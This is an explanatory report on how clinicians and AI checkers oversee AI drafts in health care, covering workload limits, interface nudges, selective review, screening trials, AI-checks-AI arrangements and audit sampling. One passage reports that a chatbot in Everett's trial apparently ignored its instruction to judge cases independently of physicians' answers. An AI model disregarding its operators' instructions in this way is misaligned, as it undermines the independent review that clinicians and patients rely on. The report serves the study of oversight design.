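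Some directors told Bredt that 100 slides is too many for anyone, while others thought that some people work better above that number because they get into a rhythm. The English mammogram study gives some support to the second view, since readers sped up during long sessions without detecting fewer cancers. Nobody has done the equivalent research for AI drafts, so any limit chosen now would be as arbitrary as CLIA's was. That is a better reason to start with a provisional limit and revise it, which cytology has been slow to do, than to have no limit, because an employer who assigns 1,000 drafts a day is also choosing a number without evidence.

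The most serious objection to limits is that they cost money and can reduce access to care. Under a daily limit of 100 drafts per reviewer, a health system with 1,000 drafts a day would need ten full-time reviewers, or 40 physicians with two hours each. If it couldn't find them, patients would wait longer for answers or get none. In surgery, cutting the number of rooms per anesthesiologist from four to two might prevent death or a major complication in about seven of every 1,000 patients, if the association in Burns's study is causal. But a hospital that couldn't hire more anesthesiologists would have to postpone half of those operations, and the delays might do more harm than the lower ratio would prevent.

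But this shortage exists with or without a limit. If a draft needs 288 seconds of review and the employer can't provide that much time, patients already aren't getting the review they were promised. The employer could instead review fewer drafts, but do it properly, and decide openly which drafts can go out unreviewed.

Workload limits might be easier to enforce for AI drafts than they were for slides. Bredt had never seen a laboratory notice on its own that someone had screened too many slides, because the forms recorded slides and hours but somebody had to calculate the rate. When inspectors found a violation, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide from that day. Software that sends AI drafts to reviewers can record when each one was opened and approved, so it could block the 13th draft in an hour.

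### Has anyone proposed a number for AI?

No legislature or regulator appears to have proposed a limit in 2025 or 2026 on how many AI decisions one person may review in health care. Yet Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills in the first half of the year, and governors in 20 states had signed 29 of them. The new measures on human review mostly concern who makes the decision and whether that person uses independent judgment.

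California's AB 1979, for example, requires clinics and hospitals to take "reasonable steps" from January 2027 to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI advice, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. A court might decide that 29 seconds per recommendation isn't reasonable, but the requirement gives hospitals no number to plan around. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association as the bill's sponsor. The union also campaigned for the state's nurse-to-patient ratios, so it is familiar with the effects of numerical limits.

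Measures aimed at insurers take a similar approach. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a Washington law that lets only licensed or qualified health professionals deny prior authorization, and a Utah law that requires their independent medical judgment. According to LeadingAge, HR 9734, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require physicians to attest that they used such judgment whenever a Medicare Advantage plan issues an AI-assisted denial. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could sign 50 attestations just as fast. The bill would also let the government audit how plans use AI, and those audits would be more informative if they included the number of cases each doctor reviews per hour.

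The nearest thing to a numerical limit comes from an August 2026 report for Australia's industry department. Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum review load for each reviewer over a stated period, set according to the level of risk. They don't give a figure, and the report covers AI agents in organizations generally, so a hospital that adopted the idea would have to work out its own limit for each kind of decision.

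## Can the review task be changed so that people check better?

A workload limit gives reviewers time, but they may not spend it checking. In a *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that clinicians' watchfulness is too unreliable to depend on and suggested designing systems to support it. Researchers have since tested several changes to what reviewers see and when they see it. Changes to shifts and to what reviewers must write down seem to have been tested much less with AI.

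### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes a reviewer record an independent judgment before seeing the AI's. The term also covers other steps that interrupt a quick decision, such as the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that medicine used before AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They reasoned that people won't make the effort to weigh every suggestion, so they rely on a general opinion of the AI, and explanations can't help them if they don't think about them.

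Researchers showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds, participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In others, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

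When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time. They found it 27% of the time with forcing and 49% of the time with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and its three versions did about equally well. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no difference to accuracy. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a hospital that chose a design by staff survey might well pick one that protects less.

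Results with professionals are less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians diagnostic cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so these physicians had little to gain by resisting it. Answering first didn't help in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment either, where the AI became much worse.

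Forcing seems to make people rely less on the AI in general, which helps when they know better than the AI and hurts when they don't. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. A clinic that wants two independent opinions also has to keep the reviewer's answer from the AI.

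The extra time this takes varies. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they answered first. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, and the gap grew from 57 seconds to 92 after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. Draft replies would need a lot of extra time, because answering the ibuprofen question independently means opening the chart. In the earlier example, that took 120 of the 180 seconds needed to write the whole reply.

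A 30-second wait is cheaper, at $1.25 of a physician's time. Under the error rate and harm assumed earlier for the ibuprofen reply, it pays for itself if it raises the share of errors caught by just over six percentage points. Forcing raised that share by 19 points in the meal study, but a physician with a full inbox may spend the 30 seconds reading something else.

### Colors that warn of a doubtful answer

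A reviewer could also get a warning about which answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues' 2026 randomized trial of behavioral nudges tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six written cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained errors. The nudge combined color-coded signals of confidence in the AI's advice with an accuracy anchor, which was meant to set expectations of how often the AI is right.

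The value of such colors depends on where they come from. Colors assigned by someone who knows the answers would show the most that reviewers could gain, but a clinic has to produce them without knowing the answers. A real system could have the model rate its confidence, run the same question several times, or compare the model's answers with those of other models. These signals fail when every model makes the same mistake or lacks the same fact. For example, a drafting tool that can't access the medication list may report high confidence that ibuprofen is safe.

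Errors are also much rarer in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose the software colors 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones red. If half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of the red ones are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the software colors 16 of them red along with 98 correct ones, so only 14% of the red drafts are wrong. The other four wrong drafts get no warning, and their color may make the reviewer check them less carefully.

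Other experiments suggest modest benefits. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When people saw the AI's probabilities, recovery from its wrong answers rose from 27.5% to 35.0%, but agreement with its correct answers fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In Buçinca's experiment, a message about the AI's uncertainty did no better than an explanation alone.

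The same software could highlight doubtful passages in a draft, such as one about dosage, so that a hurried physician knows where to look. But unmarked text may then look safe, as unmarked areas apparently did to Chen's mammogram readers. Highlighting also can't show that a sentence is missing.

### When explanations help and when they persuade

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's predictions about skin images in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, which was wrong for two of the images. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in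 accuracy, in percentage points, from participants' unaided answers.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it improved average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That trade-off may suit someone worried about a mole, but it suits reviewers less because their job is to catch the AI's wrong answers.

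In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease, and wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a "firewall". But without AI, these physicians put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases. They had few correct diagnoses to change, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't lower accuracy. Medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

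Physicians gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which could help a reviewer decide when to ask a colleague.

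The order in which physicians saw the AI's output also mattered, though less clearly. The share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw its output and written explanation first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a proposal to have users give their own hypothesis first and then let the AI suggest other conditions to consider.

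A list of other conditions can mislead as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's advice in different formats or no advice. When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five possibilities followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. These percentages are rough because the AI was wrong in only four to seven cases, depending on the format.

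Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians spot errors. But these radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

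*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often as before. The main exception is the LSAT experiment, where written explanations from a language model increased recovery from wrong answers (27.5% to 47.5%). This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, a fault readers can see for themselves. By contrast, an explanation that ibuprofen is a common treatment for knee pain gives the physician nothing to check against the patient's medication list.

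### Linking each claim to its source

Links to sources could make checking quicker if the source settles the question. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

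In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it. The sources may not have caused this difference, because a physician already convinced by the AI's answer is more likely to see support for it. Relying on apparent support was also sensible on average, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support and 65.8% when they didn't.

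A link to the patient's own record is easier to judge than a link to a textbook, because the reviewer only has to see whether, for example, the medication list includes warfarin. But links only help reviewers check what the draft says. The ibuprofen draft has no sentence about blood thinners, so it would have no link to the medication list. The software would be safer if it showed the medication list and the latest kidney test beside every draft that recommends ibuprofen, even when the draft mentions neither.

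### Giving a reason for agreeing

Overruling an AI often takes more writing than agreeing with it, as Toro-Tobon's example of the thyroid nodule showed. A clinic could remove that difference by requiring physicians to give a reason either way, and to cite their evidence or state that they have none. A physician who approves the ibuprofen draft would write "no blood thinner on today's medication list" or "chart not opened".

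*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists methods that have reduced overreliance on AI, including having people give reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. It also warns that too much friction adds mental load and can lower performance. The paper is about AI-assisted writing, so its evidence for clinical review is indirect.

Reviewers would probably soon have a stock phrase for each kind of draft. Letting them admit that there is no evidence makes the record more informative, because a manager would learn far more from 900 approvals marked "chart not opened" than from an override rate. A patient's lawyer could also use that record, so few physicians will choose this option unless the clinic has agreed in advance which drafts don't need the chart.

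### Shorter shifts and rotation

The English mammogram readers detected as many cancers late in long sessions as at the start, so shorter shifts, the traditional remedy for fatigue, might not have helped them. Breaks are more likely to help people who supervise live chats, because they can miss a signal when their attention wanders. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed the automation's failures only when they had other tasks. An uninterrupted hour for the inbox may therefore help more than the same amount of time scattered between patients.

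With rotation, physicians could answer some messages without a draft. This would keep them in practice and remind them what a message requires before they see a suggested answer. Based on the earlier figures, each such reply would take 40 seconds longer than carefully reviewing a draft.

Variety may also make reviewers more willing to do the job. Faas and colleagues drew up 12 design considerations from their workshops and research on satisfying work, but didn't test whether these improve error detection. Their participants liked some approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases, better than checking every exam answer. They also enjoyed checking the easy tests, which are unlikely to contain the worst errors.

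### What fits into 29 seconds

A reviewer who must check 1,000 drafts in an eight-hour day has 28.8 seconds for each. The table shows how much time the measures would add. The times for the typed reason, the color and the records are assumptions.

| Measure | Change per draft | Change per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, as in Everett's trial | +57 seconds | +15.8 hours |
| Waiting 30 seconds for the AI's answer | +30 seconds | +8.3 hours |
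| Typing a reason | +10 seconds | +2.8 hours |
| Looking at a confidence color | +1 second | +17 minutes |
| Seeing the relevant records beside the draft | −100 seconds | −27.8 hours |

Everett's cases were much harder than a typical message, so 57 seconds is probably too high for an inbox. Even so, forcing is impractical for every draft at this volume. A typed reason would take a third of the available time and would probably become a stock phrase. Confidence colors fit easily into that time, but they are only as reliable as the software that assigns them. Protected review time doesn't make each decision take longer, though a clinic has to keep other work out of it.

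Putting the records beside the draft is the most promising measure because it shortens the check itself. If a physician would otherwise spend 120 seconds opening the chart and can instead read the relevant lines in 20, careful review would take 40 seconds instead of 140. One person could then review 720 drafts in eight hours instead of about 205, which is still short of 1,000. A clinic could also use slower methods for some drafts, since a 30-second wait on 50 of them adds only 25 minutes, but it would first have to decide which drafts to select.

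## Can people review fewer decisions without losing safety?

A clinic can give its reviewers more time per decision by sending them fewer decisions. Under selective review, a person sees only some of the AI's outputs, chosen by risk, by the AI's uncertainty or at random. The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists in a large Swedish trial did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers.

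### How a threshold divides the work

Software scores every output for how likely it is to be wrong. In screening, it instead scores how likely the patient is to have the disease. The clinic picks a threshold, and outputs that score above it go to a reviewer. The rest get a lighter check or none.

Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 replies and 200 of them are wrong. The software gives each draft a score, and the scores are spread like the physician's suspicion scores in the earlier example, averaging 40 for correct drafts and 60 for wrong ones. A careful review takes 140 seconds, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong drafts they see, which is about the best result in the trials with clinicians.

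| Drafts that a person reads | Number read | Reviewer hours | Share of those that are wrong | Wrong drafts nobody reads | Wrong drafts that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 389 | 2% | 0 | 80 |
| Score above 40 | about 5,100 | 198 | 4% | 5 | 83 |
| Score above 50 | about 1,720 | 67 | 10% | 32 | 99 |
| Score above 60 | about 320 | 13 | 31% | 100 | 140 |

Reading half the drafts instead of all of them saves 191 hours and lets through only about three more errors. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 saves another 54 hours but lets through 41 more errors.

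A clinic that has only 67 hours for review could also spread them over all 10,000 drafts. Each draft would get 24 seconds, which isn't enough time to open the chart. If reviewers caught 20% of errors at that pace, 160 wrong drafts would reach patients instead of 99.

Selection also makes errors more common in the queue. At a threshold of 50, one queued draft in ten is wrong instead of one in 50, and the reviewer may catch a larger share of the errors because of the prevalence effect. If that share rose from 60% to 70%, about 82 wrong drafts would reach patients. Reading every draft carefully would let through only slightly fewer and take about six times as long.

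All of this depends on the accuracy of the score. If the software wrongly assigns high confidence to the ibuprofen draft, nobody reads it. A clinic can guard against this by requiring a person to review every draft that recommends a drug, whatever its score.

A 2019 feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, measured the same trade-off with 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer. An AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Not reading those that scored 5 or lower would have cut the reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers from review. Not reading those that scored 1 or 2 would have cut the reading by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers.

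### The Swedish screening trial

In European screening programs, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to this double reading or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read almost all the others.

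Hernström and colleagues let radiologists see the risk score as they read. Knowing how common cancer was in each risk group was meant to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw those marks only after finishing an unaided reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers are the best available measure of what screening missed.

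| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasizes that 12% fewer interval cancers occurred with AI. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

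Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer early can still spare a woman harsher treatment, but the trial hasn't yet measured whether it did.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The AI group had about 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the control group, so the trial supports fewer readings per case but not leaving cases unread. It also doesn't show that one radiologist without AI is as good as two, because the single reader had the AI's risk scores and marks.

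The radiologists also used their own judgment. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 38.9% of them. But radiologists may spend less time on a mammogram if the AI has labeled it normal. In Germany's national program, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labeled normal and 30 seconds on unlabeled ones, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the mammograms labeled normal are probably easier to read.

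### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial with 31,301 women came closer to testing cases that no radiologist reads. AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the share of women called back also rose by nearly 15%.

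Radiologists also double-read every mammogram in the trial in the usual way, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, so no woman depended on the AI alone. That made the trial safe to run and meant these radiologists could find cancers the AI had dismissed. Cancers that both strategies missed would show up only in later follow-up, as in MASAI.

The overall detection rate can also rise even if cancers are missed among the unread mammograms, provided radiologists with AI support find enough additional cancers among the others. That net gain benefits women on average, but it doesn't help a woman whose cancer was missed in the unread group. The researchers, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, say a program with unread mammograms would need automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces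 radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

### Learning when to hand a case to a clinician

Learning to defer takes into account both the AI's score and how well the clinician would do on the same case, whereas a threshold uses only the score. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research, learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases. It finds the scores at which the AI has been more reliable than clinicians, accepts the AI's answer at those scores, and sends the other cases to a clinician.

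On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%. The test used old cases, and DeepMind described the settings as "hypothetical". On tuberculosis X-rays, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no rule for deferring to clinicians would have helped significantly, because deferral only works if the confidence score separates the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

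Deferral also depends on the AI and the clinician being good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the AI was better at recognizing early liver scarring. Combining them cut the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92%. The reduction can be much smaller in daily use. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a chest X-ray tool already in service and estimated that its method would reduce clinicians' burden by only 4.8%.

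*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a system that decides which cases to send to a radiologist, using 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. Letting the system choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did not improve accuracy. When it could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38.2% of cases went to a person.

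The best version did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, so it was assigning whole types of question rather than identifying difficult images. A clinic could similarly try sorting messages by topic. But Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, and real reviewers differ. Their two larger tests also used simulated AI answers.

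### Review after the conversation

In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, a physician had to watch every chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), in which the physician's oversight comes after the chat. g-AMIE questions the patient but may not give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message for the physician.

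*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* compared the AI system g-AMIE with early-career physicians and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three groups worked under the same restrictions in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other clinicians. The restrictions probably worsened the clinicians' performance, since physicians are used to giving advice during a consultation and had no training in working this way.

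Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review five cases in the time three consultations take. The saving is useful, but far too small to support an oversight ratio of hundreds to one.

The reviewers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits. Independent physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after editing. By the paper's percentages, the edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Regression toward the mean may explain part of the decline, because a diagnosis that starts out good has more room to get worse. But reviewers consistently corrected invented details, and their edits improved the advice on follow-up.

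### AI that checks AI

g-AMIE has a reviewer of its own. A second AI agent reads each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain personal medical advice. Independent raters found no such advice in 90% of the conversations. The rule itself is hard to apply: when three people labeled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on only 80%. A checker can't be much more reliable than the definition it works from.

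Other systems arrange checkers in tiers, so that only difficult cases reach a person. *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, a 2025 design by Yubin Kim and colleagues, is modeled on a clinic's hierarchy, and its AI agents pass harder cases to a higher tier. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Hippocratic AI's Polaris has a separate safety agent that monitors its conversations with patients.

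Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* reports that a single agent's accuracy fell to 16% when it handled 80 tasks at once, while a group of specialized agents stayed accurate. That is a good reason to divide work among several agents, but the study didn't test whether one agent catches another's mistakes.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after someone finds an error. The researchers replayed hospital cases day by day to several AI systems and stopped at each system's first serious mistake. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the mistakes. Explaining the problem and giving the right action fixed 73.6%, but 30.2% of these corrections led to a new, potentially unsafe decision soon afterwards. A checker that sends a draft back therefore has to check the new version too.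 The study also used an AI judge to rate decisions. It differed from clinicians most on potential harm, the rating a safety checker most needs to get right.

The main weakness of an AI checker is that it may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. g-AMIE's conversation and checking agents both run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even models from different companies may have learned the same outdated advice from the same web pages.

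Suppose an AI model gets 200 of 10,000 drafts wrong, and a second model that checks the drafts misses 10% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 20 wrong drafts get through. But if 60 of the 200 errors come from a false claim that both models treat as true, the checker misses all 60, plus 10% of the other 140, so 74 get through.

| Wrong drafts that get through | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
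|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 74 |
| Two checkers | 2 | 61 |

A second checker removes nine tenths of the remaining errors when the models' errors are independent, but hardly helps when the models share the same errors. A test using only invented mistakes might show a 10% miss rate in both columns, because those mistakes may not include the ones the models share.

A different source of information would probably help more than another model. A simple program that blocks any reply recommending ibuprofen when the chart lists a blood thinner needs no medical judgment, so it can't repeat the AI's errors of judgment. But it would catch only the errors someone had anticipated.

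### When review makes the answers worse

If an AI is better than its reviewers, their changes may do more harm than good. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that, like review, involved making decisions.

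Newer clinical results are similar. The diagnostic AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored higher alone than physicians who used it, and editing made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than it made them better. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports that AMIE matched or exceeded primary care physicians on core clinical skills in video calls with actors. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study.

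As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer can spoil fewer good drafts before review does more harm than good. If an AI gets 9,800 of 10,000 drafts right and a reviewer fixes a third of the 200 wrong ones, the reviewer corrects about 67 drafts. Spoiling 0.7% of the good drafts would cancel that gain. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same reviewer could spoil 8% of the good drafts before doing net harm.

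This is an argument for leaving some AI decisions unreviewed, and Utah's refill program is phasing out physician review. But accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose the reviewer corrects 67 drafts and introduces errors into 98 others that were correct, so accuracy falls. If five of the 67 corrected errors would each have caused a serious bleed, and the 98 new ones only send patients to unnecessary appointments, most people would still want the reviewer.

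An AI can also make dangerous decisions before reaching a correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues looked at cases from a Chinese hospital in which an AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis. In 55.2% of them, it had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, often by omitting something urgent. All of these cases would have counted as successes in a test of diagnostic accuracy.

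Even in the Swedish trial, the benefit of AI may have been uneven. Screening with AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference may be due to chance. The trial also didn't record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether all groups benefited equally.

Clinicians may still add something even when the AI diagnoses as well as they do. In the Boston study, independent raters judged AMIE's plans as safe as those of the primary care providers, but Brodeur and colleagues report that the providers' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

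None of this shows that reviewers would catch rare, severe errors. In one deployment that Chen and colleagues cite, 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical record. Asking reviewers to read everything to find such errors may be the least effective way to use them.

It would be better to work out where serious errors are likely. Suppose an AI is right in 99% of 10,000 drafts, but 60 of its 100 errors affect the 300 patients with kidney disease. The error rate is then 20% for those patients and 0.4% for everyone else. A physician who reviewed all 300 of their drafts would see 60% of the errors by reading 3% of the drafts. The clinic can do this only if it has measured errors separately for those patients, because the overall figure of 99% doesn't show that their error rate is higher.

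## How can an audit show whether the AI and its reviewers are working?

A clinic that no longer reads every AI draft needs another way to find out how often the drafts are wrong. The usual way is an audit, in which someone carefully checks a sample of cases and calculates an error rate. The audit has to cover the reviewers as well as the AI. Utah's program for AI prescription renewals, which began in January 2026, is a useful example because the state has published its audit plan and some early results.

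### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor checks 250 randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious error. The AI may still make serious errors that the sample happened to miss. If a share p of all drafts contains one, the chance that n random drafts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually work out how large p could be before a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, to a good approximation:

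highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ n

This is the "rule of three", and the result is a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Random cases with no serious error | The error rate could still be | Serious errors in 100,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single serious error in the 250 would raise the bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one draft in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audited drafts with no serious errors. At the 140 seconds assumed earlier for a careful review, that is nearly 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one physician. Most clinics couldn't spare that much physician time, so they can't establish such a low error rate by random audit alone.

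The rule also holds only if auditors notice every serious error. If they catch a share c of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × c). In Biro's simulation, physicians fixed about a third of the planted errors. If auditors did no better, the error rate could still be as high as 3.6% after 250 clean cases, and confirming the target of one in 10,000 would take 90,000 clean cases. Auditors with the chart open and no queue waiting should do better, but a clinic has to test whether they do.

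### Looking where the serious errors are

Random samples work well for common errors. If 5% of drafts give the wrong clinic hours, a random sample of 300 drafts will contain about 15 with that mistake. That is enough to place the true rate between roughly 3% and 8%, and to show the clinic what needs fixing.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 drafts a year, of which 2,000 go to patients on blood thinners. Forty drafts contain a dangerous error, and 30 of those are for patients on blood thinners. A random sample of 500 drafts would contain 0.2 dangerous errors on average, so about four audits in five would find none. A random sample of 500 from the blood-thinner group would contain seven or eight on average.

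An auditor can combine the two approaches by sampling 400 of the 2,000 drafts in the blood-thinner group and 100 of the other 98,000. Six errors among the 400 would suggest about 30 in the whole group. Finding no errors among the 100 would still be consistent with an error rate of 3%, or nearly 3,000 dangerous errors in the other 98,000 drafts. A risk-weighted sample helps auditors find the errors they expect, but it is poor at ruling out others, so a clinic also needs a reasonably large random sample.

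### Starting again after an update

An audit result applies only to the version of the AI that the auditor checked. If the vendor replaces the model, the count of clean cases has to start again at zero, even if the old model had 1,000.

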